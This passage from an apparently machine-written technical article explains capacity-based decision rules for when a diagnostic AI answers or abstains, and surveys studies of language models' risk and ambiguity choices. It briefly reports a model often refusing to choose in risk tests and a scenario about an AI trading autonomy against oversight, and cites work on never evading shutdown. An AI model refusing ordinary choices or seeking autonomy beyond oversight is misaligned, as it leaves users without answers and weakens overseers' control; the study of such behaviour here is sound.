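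The neo-additive capacity needs an adjustment before it fits the theorem. If δ = 0.15 and α = 1 applied to the device as well, a known chance of 0.9 would receive a weight of 0.765, which contradicts ν = P on the source. The weights would also jump near certainty, which contradicts continuity. But the designer can exempt the device. For an event A that depends on both the diagnosis and an independent device, let a be the device's chance of producing A if the model is right, and b its chance if the model is wrong. Then set

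ν(A) = (1 − δ)[P(right)·a + P(wrong)·b] + δ[α·min(a, b) + (1 − α)·max(a, b)].

When A depends only on the device, a equals b and ν(A) is the known probability. When A is "the model is right", a is 1, b is 0, and the formula gives the neo-additive weight of 0.765. The running example is therefore compatible with all six axioms.

### What the source makes measurable

The source gives a capacity's weights a meaning. If an event has a weight of 0.765, a bet on it is as good as a bet on the device with a known 0.765 chance of winning. This chance is the event's matching probability. Van Oosten and Wang prove that the first four axioms guarantee exactly one matching probability for every event, and that these numbers form a continuous capacity that agrees with P on the source.

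The argument resembles a procedure for measuring ν. The system chooses between a bet that the model is right and a bet, for the same prize, that the device shows a number below p. It weakly prefers the first bet at p = 0 and the second at p = 1. Continuity ensures that it is indifferent at some p, and strict risk monotonicity ensures that there is only one such p. If that p is 0.765, then ν(right) = 0.765. Utility and the distortion g don't affect this value, because both bets have the same two payoffs and g acts on both weights in the same way.

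The source also defines system 2 as more ambiguity averse than system 1 if, whenever system 1 ranks a bet on the device at least as high as a bet on some event, system 2 does too. This holds exactly when ν₂(A) ≤ ν₁(A) for every event A.

The words "every event" distinguish ambiguity aversion from low confidence. Two systems can both state a 0.9 probability of being right and have α = 1, while δ is 0.05 for the first and 0.15 for the second. The second system gives less weight to both "right" (0.765 instead of 0.855) and "wrong" (0.085 instead of 0.095). Both bets are less attractive to it, so it is more ambiguity averse. A system that only revises its probability from 0.9 to 0.8 also lowers the weight of "right", but it raises the weight of "wrong" from 0.1 to 0.2, so it becomes less confident but not more ambiguity averse.

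If two systems share the same u and g, the more ambiguity-averse one abstains whenever the other does, since abstaining has a sure payoff. But if a doctor's error rate is also ambiguous, greater aversion lowers the value of both deferring and answering, so it can favor either one.

To set an absolute standard, Van Oosten and Wang call a preference ambiguity neutral if adding the same disjoint event to two others never changes which is the better bet. Neutrality makes ν an ordinary probability. A preference is ambiguity averse if it is more averse than some neutral one. This holds exactly when ν has a non-empty core, which is a weaker condition than supermodularity. The urn capacity that gave blue a weight of 0.5 has a non-empty core, so it counts as ambiguity averse even though its integral is not a worst case. With a distortion in the model, the worst-case reading is that the system applies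 its rank-dependent valuation under each probability in the core and takes the lowest result. That reading holds exactly when ν itself is supermodular.

### Caution about stakes or caution about models

Without an unambiguous source, choices may fail to reveal why a system is cautious. Van Oosten and Wang show this with a formula that is well known in economics. Let Q be a reference probability, and let H(μ|Q) be the relative entropy of μ, a measure of how far μ departs from Q. The system values an act X at

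the minimum, over all probabilities μ, of [expected payoff of X under μ + β·H(μ|Q)].

This rule can describe a system that cares only about expected payoffs but doubts Q. The system considers every alternative to Q, and the second term penalizes alternatives more the further they are from Q. A smaller β means more doubt. By a standard identity, the minimum equals −β ln E[exp(−X/β)], with the expectation taken under Q. This ranks acts exactly as expected utility does with the utility function −exp(−x/β), so the same choices also fit a system that trusts Q completely and dislikes large losses.

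In the diagnosis with Q(right) = 0.9 and β = 2, the minimizing probability on the first reading lowers the chance of being right to 0.42. The expected payoff is then about −1.88, and the penalty adds about 1.37, so answering is worth about −0.50. On the second reading, the chance stays at 0.9, but the utilities of a right answer, an abstention and an error are −0.61, −1 and −7.39. Answering has an expected utility of −1.28, so it is again worse than abstaining. No choice among acts on this one space of events could distinguish the two explanations.

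A case with known odds can show whether uncertainty about Q or aversion to losses explains an abstention. Suppose the system has a diagnosis with a known 0.9 chance of being right. If uncertainty about Q explained the earlier abstention, the system now values the answer at its expected payoff of 0.5 and gives it. If aversion to losses explained it, the system abstains again. The two causes need different remedies. More validation data might make a system answer more often if it abstained because of uncertainty, but wouldn't help one whose utility function penalizes errors too heavily.

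A preference for mixtures of equally good acts is not a reliable sign of ambiguity aversion. Van Oosten and Wang construct an example in which an agent always favors such mixtures but is not ambiguity averse, since the agent's matching probabilities for some event and its complement sum to more than 1. The agent favors mixtures because it is pessimistic about known probabilities.

### Other starting points

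Buchak's *A unified treatment of risk and ambiguity within a rank-dependent framework* (2025) reaches the same kind of formula without a source given in advance. The decision maker assigns "as-if" probabilities to events, which are additive where she regards the events as unambiguous and non-additive elsewhere, and then distorts these probabilities according to her attitude to risk. Van Oosten and Wang point out that the existence of matching probabilities is an axiom in this approach, whereas they derive it.

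An abstention rule uses the same condition, g(ν(right)) ≥ threshold, whether the preferences or an external device determine which events are unambiguous, but the check on that condition differs. If the preferences determine them, a model that wrongly treats its benchmark accuracy as a known chance could still satisfy the axioms. With an external device, the engineer decides what counts as known.

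Baillon and colleagues do not require known chances. In source theory, a source is any family of events that belong together, such as the draws from one urn or the movements of one stock index. The theory applies to a source if it is uniform, which means that preferences among acts on that source depend only on the distribution of outcomes under some probability P_S. An event A then has weight w_S(P_S(A)), where each source S has its own weighting function w_S. Someone can assign the same failure probabilities to a local and a foreign supplier's parts and still prefer the local supplier, because their weighting function for the foreign source is more pessimistic.

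The X-rays from one hospital might form a source. That source would be uniform only if any two predictions with the same P_S of being right were equally good bets. If the model does worse on images from portable scanners at the same stated confidence, the designer must correct the probabilities or split the source. Within one source the rule is an ordinary cut-off on P_S, but the cut-off can differ between sources. A model could answer at 0.88 for a familiar hospital and abstain at 0.92 for a new one, as it did earlier when δ varied between patients.

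The theory also compares two ambiguous sources directly. It uses a function that Baillon and colleagues call a pmatcher, which takes each probability in one source and gives the probability in the other at which a bet is equally good. If the second source is a device with known chances, the pmatcher gives the matching probability. Neither source has to be a device, so the function can help when choosing between a model and a doctor whose error rates nobody knows exactly.

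Besides aversion, source theory has a second component that its proponents call insensitivity, a failure to distinguish well between intermediate likelihoods. In the extreme, it leads people to treat every uncertain event as a 50–50 chance. A system whose matching probability is 0.1 + 0.8p for every p between 0.05 and 0.95 has neo-additive weights with δ = 0.2 and α = 0.5. The weights of an event and its complement sum to 1, so by one common definition the system neither likes nor dislikes ambiguity. Baillon and colleagues call this "ambiguity indifference" and distinguish it from neutrality, because ambiguity still changes decisions.

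Insensitivity makes the system more reluctant to answer when the loss from an error is large and more willing when it is small. If the system follows expected utility for known chances and an error carries a loss of 4, it needs a matching probability of 0.8, so p must be at least 0.875 instead of 0.8. If the loss is only 0.25, the required matching probability is 0.2, and p = 0.125 is enough. A designer who tested the system only on errors with large losses might mistake insensitivity for aversion.

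Source theory has done well in tests of how people choose. It also needs far fewer numbers than a general capacity, and Wakker (2025), in *The History of Prospect Theory for Risk and Its Future for Ambiguity*, gives this as the reason for developing it. But Wakker, one of the theory's architects, agrees with Savage that people should make a best guess at the probabilities and then proceed as if they were known. The theory's success in predicting human behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an AI system should follow it.

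*Aggregate then evaluate* keeps the given source and the first four axioms but replaces the last two with a version of cumulative dominance, the main axiom of Sarin and Wakker. Under this axiom, X ~ Y if, for every amount x, a bet that X pays more than x is exactly as good as a bet that Y pays more than x. The resulting theorem places almost no restriction on the attitude to risk. The model can evaluate the payoff distribution that ν gives an act with any statistic γ that is continuous and strictly higher for better distributions, whereas the Choquet integral uses the mean. For example, γ can be expected utility or rank-dependent utility.

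An example with Ellsberg's urn shows how much depends on that choice. A bet on red pays $4, a bet on blue $6 and a bet on yellow $5, and a fourth option pays a certain $1. Suppose the matching probabilities are 0.25 for blue and 0.28 for yellow. Ranking by expected value puts blue first and the sure dollar last. Ranking by the expected square root of the payoff reverses the whole order. If the sure dollar represents abstaining, two systems with the same ν can therefore disagree about when to abstain, with one ranking it first and the other last.

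The freedom to choose γ could help a hospital whose clinicians disagree about risk. The theorem permits averaging certainty equivalents at different degrees of risk aversion. Suppose one clinician is risk neutral and another has the exponential utility with β = 2. The first would want the model to answer once ν(right) reaches 0.80, and the second only once it reaches 0.94. At 0.90 their certainty equivalents are 0.50 and −0.50, so the averaged rule's cut-off is almost exactly 0.90.

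The theories lead to the following rules for a right-or-wrong answer, where t is the utility threshold [u(s) − u(−L)] / [u(1) − u(−L)]:

| Theory | What it takes as given | When to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choquet expected utility, with a source | A source with known chances, and expected utility on it | ν(right) ≥ t |
| Van Oosten and Wang | A source with known chances | g(ν(right)) ≥ t |
| Buchak | No probabilities; preferences show which events are unambiguous | g(ν(right)) ≥ t |
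| Source theory | A division of events into uniform sources | w_S(P_S(right)) ≥ t |
| *Aggregate then evaluate* | A source with known chances | γ of the answer's payoff distribution ≥ γ of a sure s |

With the payoffs fixed, the first three rules and the last all amount to a cut-off on ν(right). The cut-off can differ between rules, but all four rank patients in the same order as candidates for an answer. If an answer can also be wrong but harmless, the last rule can rank patients in ways that no choice of u and g reproduces, and the hospital has to decide whether to allow such rankings.

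## Where learned systems fail the axioms

The axioms can describe an AI model's own choices, as when a hospital tells a language model the penalty for an error and lets it decide whether to diagnose or abstain. They can also constrain an outer rule, a short program that designers apply to the model's outputs. For the pneumonia model, the outer rule compares the weight for "right" with 0.8, then releases or withholds the diagnosis.

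Ordinary training does not enforce the axioms, so whether a model's own choices satisfy them has to be tested. An outer rule that computes Choquet integrals from one fixed capacity can satisfy them by construction. Even so, it can make bad decisions if its list of states, its payoffs or its weights are wrong.

The two readings overlap when the outer rule gets its weights by prompting the model. Suppose the rule uses the model's reported probability of being right, which is 0.82 under one wording of the question and 0.78 under another. If the threshold for answering lies between these values, the program answers in the first case and abstains in the second, although the patient, the acts and the payoffs are the same. No single capacity produces both decisions, so the program and the model together violate axioms that the program alone satisfies.

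### Rankings, states and acts

The theory needs a ranking of every pair of acts. An outer rule supplies one by assigning a number to every act, but the numbers may hide that nobody at the hospital has a view on how the acts compare. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows how this can happen when a system learns what people value from forced choices. Someone who must pick between two answers they cannot compare may pick at random and reverse the choice next time. In the system's data, these choices look like those of a person who has a complete ranking but makes mistakes.

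More obviously, a model's choices can fail to provide a ranking when it picks none of the options. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 very often refuses to choose between a sure payoff and a gamble. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios by producing a single letter, and Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on something other than the letters on offer. A refusal or a stray word does not prove that the options are incomparable for the model, but it leaves the tester without the comparison that the theorem requires.

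The states must be mutually exclusive, cover everything that could happen, and determine the outcome of each act. On the ward, three lung conditions that can each be present or absent give eight states, including states for patients with more than one of them. But a patient with a blood clot in the lung and a patient having a panic attack both fall into the state "none of the three". The standing protocol might be fatal for one and harmless for the other, so this state does not determine the outcome of abstaining. The designer has to add states or assume the worst payoff.

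When testing the model's own choices, the tester also has to know which states those choices respond to. In one scenario from Mikaelson and colleagues, an AI system can either make 14 in 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10. Claude Opus 5 took the 14, although the gamble averages 45. It said that autonomy was not worth maximizing and that a faulty framework might grant broad freedom without anyone catching the fault. A tester who lists only the two stated outcomes and treats autonomy as the payoff would infer extreme risk aversion. If the tester also lists uncaught errors, ordinary expected utility could explain the choice. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reflect the real causes of a choice, so the tester cannot rely on the model's explanation alone to identify the relevant states.

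The act must not affect which state occurs, and deferral breaks this requirement. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians left more conditions untreated when they received a message that the model was deferring to them than when they had no model. "The doctor is right" is therefore not a state independent of the act. A simple fix is to define the state as "the doctor would be right if paged with this message" and to measure accuracy under those conditions. Comparing two ways of paging is harder, because each state must specify whether the doctor would be right under each, and no record can show both results for the same doctor and patient. The four states of the ward's table also become eight, and the number of weights in a general capacity rises from 14 to 254.

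### Three candidates for the yardstick

The previous section's theorems also require an unambiguous source of uncertainty. A hardware random number generator qualifies because its chances are known and engineers can test it repeatedly. Its output carries no information about any patient, so the generator can help measure beliefs but cannot supply them.

An outer rule can take the generator's probabilities as given, but a language model only reads a sentence about the generator, and many sentences can describe the same chance. Risk conformity requires the model to treat those sentences alike. Mikaelson and colleagues tested something close to this with a gamble that pays 20 tokens (points in a game) or nothing, at even odds. They reworded the prompt in 37 ways that kept its information the same, for example by replacing "50%" with "5 in 10 times", and estimated the sure payment that each model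 treated as equal to the gamble. After the most variable fifth of the estimates was excluded, rewording changed this payment by up to 0.86 tokens for Claude Opus 5 and by at most 0.004 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6.

Held-out data, meaning cases with known answers that the designers kept out of training, carry information about the task. Suppose the pneumonia model was right on 900 of 1,000 such cases. If the device picks one of these cases at random, the chance that the model was right on it is exactly 0.9. But that chance is known because of the random draw, and the next patient is not drawn from these cases. If new patients come from the same population, the model's accuracy on them is probably within about two percentage points of 0.9. If a new scanner or hospital changes the population, the held-out results give no such bound. Held-out data are therefore a fair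 approximation to a yardstick before a shift, but an unreliable one afterwards, when the rule depends on it most.

The third candidate is the model's stated probabilities, which at least concern the patient in question. They are known chances only if the model is well calibrated, and even the commercial model from the first section was less well calibrated on knowledge questions than it was overall. Stating probabilities in words adds further error. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that 19 models attached higher numbers than people do to probability phrases, including negative ones such as "unlikely" and "improbable". Asking for an explanation made most models' answers less variable but did not remove the upward shift.

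A model can also estimate probabilities accurately but make choices that don't follow from them. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* reports an experiment on eight GPT models, up to GPT-5.4, whose probability estimates stayed close to those given by Bayes' rule. Yet cues with no bearing on the payoffs changed the same models' investment recommendations. This is a serious problem if the model itself decides when to abstain. A rule outside the model could make that decision using the model's probabilities and ignoring its recommendations.

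### Putting the reward function into the states

The theory also requires all outcomes to be on one scale. If designers have several candidate reward functions and make the choice between them part of the state, as the first section suggested, the Choquet integral still applies, but the answer can depend on an arbitrary choice of units.

Suppose acts *a* and *b* score 3 and 2 under the first function, and 1 and 2 under the second. The worst-case rule compares the lowest scores:

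| Act | First function | Second function | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| *b* | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *a*, second function times 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| *b*, second function times 10 | 2 | 20 | 2 |

The rule chooses *b* before the multiplication and *a* after it, as it would for any factor above 2. Adding 2 to every score under the second function also changes the choice to *a*, since *a* then scores 3 and 3, and *b* scores 2 and 4.

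Neither version of the second function is more correct. As Buchanan and Foster recall, two utility functions that represent the same preferences under expected utility can have different zeros and units. We therefore could not tell from any amount of data about what people prefer under the second function whether its scores should be ten times larger.

Averaging the two functions with equal weights avoids half of the problem. Adding a constant to all the scores under one function raises both acts' averages equally, so their ranking stays the same. But the ranking still depends on the unit. Both acts average 2 at first. After the multiplication, *b* averages 11 and the other act 6.5, which is the opposite of the worst-case ranking.

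Savage's theorem excludes this difficulty by assuming that an outcome's utility does not depend on the state. Benavoli and colleagues do not make that assumption, because their system learns a value for each whole act directly from choices. The assumption fails when the state includes the reward function, because the same missed pneumonia is then worse in some states than in others. We can then no longer separate a reward function's probability from the scale of its scores by observing choices, because doubling the scores and halving the function's weight relative to the others leaves the ranking of acts by average score unchanged.

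Two outcomes that have the same value under every candidate function would fix the scale. In the pneumonia example, the model has a known 0.85 chance of being right, and the hospital has not settled whether a wrong diagnosis is 4 or 9 times as bad as a right one is good. If abstaining scores 0 and a right diagnosis scores 1 under both functions, answering is worth 0.25 or −0.5. With equal weights the average is −0.125, so the model abstains. If abstaining still scores 0 but a wrong diagnosis scores −4 under both functions, a right one is worth 1 or 4/9. Answering is then worth 0.25 or about −0.22, and the average is just above zero, so the model answers. The ratios in dispute are 4 and 9 in both cases, so the decision depends on whether the clinicians agree about the benefit of a right diagnosis or about the harm of a wrong one.

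The worst-case rule abstains on both scales here, because changing the unit cannot make a negative score positive. That guarantee applies only to comparisons with a sure payoff of zero. Choosing between answering and deferring has the same form as choosing between *a* and *b*.

A common shortcut is to rescale each function so that the best option on the list scores 1 and the worst scores 0. If the list contains only *a* and *b*, they tie under the worst-case rule. Suppose the list also includes an option *c* that, before rescaling, scores 0 under the first function and 2 under the second. Then *b* wins, because its worst rescaled score is 2/3, while *a* and *c* each have a worst score of 0. There is no reason to choose *c* over *b*, yet adding *c* breaks the tie between *a* and *b*.

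Outcomes that are not in dispute are safer to use. The hospital might agree that the standing protocol is worth zero and that an hour of a doctor's time counts as the same loss whichever function is right. It could then express every other payoff in doctor-hours. This is still a value judgement, but the hospital can state it openly and clinicians can challenge it.

Some priorities cannot be traded against other goals, so no finite number of points can express them. Benavoli and colleagues consider an agent that must never evade an instruction to shut down, however much its task would benefit. They represent this priority with lexicographic utilities, which compare acts first by obedience to the instruction and then, if they tie, by task performance. A hospital can apply such a priority as a filter, then use the Choquet rule to rank the acts that pass.

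### Bets on urns and on words

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small open language models show Ellsberg's pattern. Versions of Qwen3 (4B and 8B), Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 7B chose between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. In a typical trial, drawing a red ball from the chosen urn won $30. The researchers varied the prize, the wording and the order of the options. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people typically do. One version of Olmo 3 appeared neutral, but its choices depended mostly on the order in which the urns appeared.

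Red was always the winning colour, so the test cannot confirm ambiguity aversion, which requires a preference for the known urn whichever colour wins. A model that assigned red a probability of 0.45 in the unspecified urn would also always choose the known urn, but it would switch to the unspecified urn if black won. Ambiguity aversion is still the likelier explanation, because the prompts gave the models no reason to expect fewer red balls than black.

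The near-perfect rate is also weak evidence of how strong the preference is. Tak and colleagues always used the models' most probable output, so even a slight preference could produce the same choice in every trial. The weight on red in the unspecified urn might be 0.49, which would hardly affect an abstention rule, or 0.05, which would stop almost any answer. To measure it, a tester would have to vary the number of red balls in the known urn until the model switched its choice, then do the same with black.

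Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*, used a procedure of this kind with words instead of urns. Models chose between a prize with a stated numerical chance and the same prize with a chance described only by a word or phrase. The researchers looked for the number at which a model chose each option half the time. This amounts to a matching probability for the phrase. The table compares some of the results, in percent, with people's usual reading of the same phrases:

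| Phrase | People | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90 | 67 | 83 | 68 | 52 |
| Likely | 80 | 5 | 65 | 50 | 46 |
| Uncertain | 50 | 36 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Unlikely | 25 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Three of the four models treated an "uncertain" chance as no better than a known chance of 3 or 4%. This is extreme ambiguity aversion if they read the word as people do, but they may have read it as "doubtful", and the choices alone don't show which. Qwen2.5 7B valued a "likely" prize below an "unlikely" one, which no sensible reading of the words explains. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were told not to calculate expected values, so they may ordinarily behave differently.

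These bets imply lower probabilities than people assign to the phrases, whereas the models in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* assigned higher ones. Models that bet more cautiously than their assigned probabilities justify would produce this difference, but the two studies differ in too many ways to confirm it. Eliciting both probabilities and bets from the same models in one study would be more informative.

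The philosopher Isaac Levi offered another possible reading of urn choices, described in *From Insurance to Urns* (Helzner, 2026). He argued that people who choose as Ellsberg predicted may have no complete ranking of the bets. On that view, the urn test would have the same flaw as the forced choices that Benavoli and colleagues criticize, because it requires an answer even where people may have no preference.

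*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) analyses a richer experiment, in which people divide a budget among assets that pay in different states, some with unknown chances. Anyone who wants to avoid ambiguity can choose equal payoffs in the ambiguous states. Researchers can compare these choices with those from an otherwise identical experiment with known chances, and can jointly test the axioms behind several theories of ambiguity. The design would suit language models well, since having them make thousands of such choices costs little.

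### How stable choices under risk are

Newer models have been tested on gambles with known chances. Mikaelson and colleagues gave fifteen OpenAI models the 20-token gamble, which has an expected value of 10. Among full-size models, the sure payment treated as equal to the gamble rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The sure amounts came in whole tokens, so 9.5 counts as risk neutral. Repeated runs of the same prompt gave a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens for Claude Opus 5 and at most 0.034 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6.

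*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found a different trend in an earlier generation of models, where the more advanced models answered classic questions about preferences more like humans. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six questions, and the older Claude 2 to only one. Telling the models to act as rational investors who follow expected utility made their answers only modestly more rational.

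Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are stable because they calculate the expected value, which is the same however the question is phrased. Their realistic scenarios partly support this. Choices were less stable when the prompt gave a quantity, such as revenue or autonomy, without saying what a low value would lead to. They hardly changed when a low value had a definite consequence, such as a bridge closure, even if the model then chose safety over the higher expected value. Stability seems to require that one decision rule clearly applies. An urn with an unspecified mixture has no expected value to calculate, so stable choices at known odds are weak evidence that choices under ambiguity would also be stable.

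Even the stable models don't have a single attitude to risk. As the expected value of a dollar gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from being risk-neutral to giving up about 8% of the expected value for certainty. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from giving up about 5% to 15%. Opus 5 also valued the token gamble at a sure 9.1 when playing for itself but 8.0 when playing for a person, while GPT-5.6 Sol valued it at 9.5 in both cases. A model that a hospital tested with points in a game might therefore be more cautious with patients.

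Text elsewhere in the prompt can also change the attitude. Tak and colleagues found that when Qwen3 4B reasoned before answering, it followed expected value closely, but it almost never gambled when told to act as a frightened person. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B research reports on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The more loss aversion a report described in people, the more the models showed in their own choices, even though the reports presented it as a bias. A guideline in the prompt that describes how cautious doctors are could therefore make a model more cautious without adding any evidence about the patient.

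Framing has produced some of the largest effects. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) put two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem to 82 models, 20 times each. The models chose option B in 4.3% of trials under one wording and 68.8% under the other. Savage's framework defines an act by the outcome it gives in each state, so two descriptions of the same act must have the same value. The result of a vote also depends on the other voters, and the wording may have changed what the models expected them to do. That explanation doesn't apply to lotteries with stated odds, where *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) found that GPT-4o and o1-mini showed different risk attitudes in English and Chinese. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), which tested GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, suggests that models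 learn such effects from human language, where the right choice often depends on context.

Models do better on some of the basic axioms. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment, all twelve models scored perfectly on choosing a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one with a lower return and higher risk. Their scores for transitivity, the absence of cycles in their choices, ranged from 0.857 to 1. Tak and colleagues found that models satisfied the expected-utility axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. But the researchers instructed the models to maximize money in the tests of continuity and independence, so high scores on those tests partly reflect arithmetic and instruction-following.

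### Reading a capacity off a model's choices

Some of these instabilities matter less for a capacity than they seem to. If a model grows more cautious as the stakes rise, its certainty equivalents change, but its matching probabilities may not, because they do not depend on utility.

Position bias does more damage. Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical portfolios labelled A and B. An unbiased model would choose each half the time, but nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on an index where 1 means no bias. Buchanan and Foster point out that this bias has no economic consequence when the portfolios are identical. But a matching probability is the probability at which two different bets are equally good, and even a modest bias can decide the choice between them.

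Suppose a model's matching probability for "right" would be 0.765 without the position bias. Suppose also that each percentage point on the device's chance adds 0.1 to the log-odds of choosing the device, and that being listed first adds 1 to an option's log-odds. The tester will measure 0.665 when the device comes first and 0.865 when it comes second. Under the pneumonia rule, with its threshold of 0.8, the model would abstain on the first measurement and answer on the second. Averaging the two measurements recovers 0.765. Buchanan and Foster use a correction of this kind, which works if the bias is the same size in both orders.

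Adding a third option can also change how a model chooses between the first two. When Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio that was clearly worse than one of the original two, the odds between those two changed in every model. On an index where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. The order of preference was fairly stable, so the effect would matter mostly near a tie. A matching probability from a two-way choice may therefore not hold when the menu also includes abstaining and deferring.

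Choices among ordinary gambles may reveal very little about beliefs. In simulations with realistic amounts of data, Helzner (2026, *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*) could easily recover a chooser's sensitivity to expected utility, but many combinations of beliefs and utilities fitted the choices almost equally well. Adding choices with known chances, which should in theory identify the utilities, narrowed the estimates by less than 1%. A capacity has more free parameters than the single probability in this model, so recovering it from such data would be even harder. Bets with equal prizes avoid the problem because the tester does not need to know the utilities.

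Helzner also applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 30 urn gambles whose ball counts were fully known, partly bounded or mostly unknown. Each model made 1,500 choices across five settings of temperature, which controls how random its output is. Helzner stresses that this did not test ambiguity aversion, because the statistical model assigned every gamble a single set of probabilities. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* reports that temperature changed how closely GPT-4o followed expected utility on both the urns and insurance claims, but Claude showed no such effect. A capacity measured at one temperature may therefore not describe the same model at another.

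Most of the evidence on ambiguity comes from models that are old as of December 2026, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models in the urn study are newer but small. The most recent models with detailed results, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were tested only with known, even odds. No published experiment appears to have measured matching probabilities for an ambiguous event and its complement in a model of that generation, so it is unknown whether such a model's choices are stable enough to reveal a capacity.

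Designers could also try to train the attitude they want. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model towards preset degrees of risk aversion, and its portfolio choices closely matched the targets. The same approach might teach a model to choose according to a capacity, but designers would first need to know which capacity to use.

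## Estimating the capacity from data

Designers usually derive a capacity from a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions that the data leave plausible. Each event gets the lowest probability that any distribution in the set gives it:

ν(A) = the minimum of P(A) over all P in the credal set.

Such a function is called a lower probability, and every lower probability is a capacity (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025, *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*). If the plausible chances of pneumonia run from 0.70 to 0.88, "pneumonia" gets a weight of 0.70 and "no pneumonia" gets 0.12 (1 − 0.88). The weights sum to 0.82, which is 0.18 less than 1, and this gap equals the width of the range.

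### Sets from model ensembles

Candidate distributions often come from an ensemble. Engineers train the same network several times from different random starting points, and each copy gives its own probabilities for a new case. *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification* (2024) computes a lower and an upper probability for each class from these probabilities.

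Take the earlier answer that pays 10 if right, 0 if harmless and −50 if harmful. Three copies assess it as follows:

| Copy | Right | Harmless | Harmful | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.6 |

The lowest probability of "right" is 0.68, from copy 2. The lowest probability of "right or harmless" is 0.86, from copy 3. The Choquet value of answering is −50 + 50 × 0.86 + 10 × 0.68 = −0.2. If abstaining is worth 0, the system abstains, although all three copies favour answering.

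Adding a copy can lower these minima but never raise them, so the capacity depends partly on how many copies the engineers trained. More copies may also add little. Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025) point out in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* that ordinary training tends to pull every copy towards the model that fits the data best, so the set leaves out other models that fit almost as well.

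Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many ways of representing uncertainty on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When a system could decline some photographs, an ordinary single network was hard to beat. The methods that beat it included both credal sets and probability distributions over predictions, which suggests that how engineers build an ensemble matters more than how they represent its disagreement. Ensembles had a clearer advantage at recognizing photographs unlike those in the training data.

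An ensemble also cannot recover disagreement that its labels omit. If two of three radiologists diagnose pneumonia and the hospital stores only the majority label, every member of the ensemble is trained on "pneumonia", and the members may agree closely about a patient on whom the radiologists disagreed. Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, train on sets of label distributions instead. Here their method would give pneumonia a probability of at least 2/3 and leave the remaining 1/3 unassigned. Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Credal Learning*, build a set of distributions by pairing every plausible patient population with every plausible labeller and including all mixtures of these pairs. They show that a modest change in the mix of patients can have a large effect if the new patients are the ones the labellers disagree about.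 Their bound on the error at a new hospital holds only if that hospital's distribution lies inside the set.

### Relative likelihood by hand

Relative likelihood provides a principled way to decide which distributions belong in the credal set. A candidate distribution's likelihood is the probability it assigns to the observed data, and its relative likelihood is that probability divided by the highest likelihood of any candidate. The credal set contains every candidate whose relative likelihood is at least a chosen plausibility level.

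Suppose the pneumonia model was right in all k of its trials. A success probability of p gives this record a likelihood of p^k. The best-fitting value is p = 1, with a likelihood of 1, so the relative likelihood is also p^k. At a level of 0.05, p is plausible if p^k is at least 0.05, which makes the lower probability of success

ν(right) = 0.05^(1/k).

This is 0.55 for k = 5 and 0.94 for k = 50. To reach the ward's threshold of 0.8, the model needs 14 trials, since 13 give only 0.794. A higher level gives a narrower set:

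| Plausibility level | ν(right) after 5 trials | ν(right) after 50 trials | Trials needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 14 |
| 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1 |

A model with a true accuracy of 0.55 would be right five times in a row only about 5% of the time, so a level of 0.05 protects against lucky records. A level of 0.95 gives almost no protection, because a single success is then enough to meet the threshold of 0.8, and a model with an accuracy of only 0.7 would get one answer right 70% of the time.

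One error in the record raises the requirement from 14 trials to 27. The amount of data also matters, even when the estimated accuracy stays at 0.9. At a level of 0.05, nine right answers in ten trials give a lower probability of 0.545, while 900 in 1,000 give 0.875. Under the ward's rule, the model abstains with the smaller record and answers with the larger one. A neo-additive capacity with α = 1 gives the same weights if δ is about 0.39 for the smaller record and 0.03 for the larger, so here the data determine δ.

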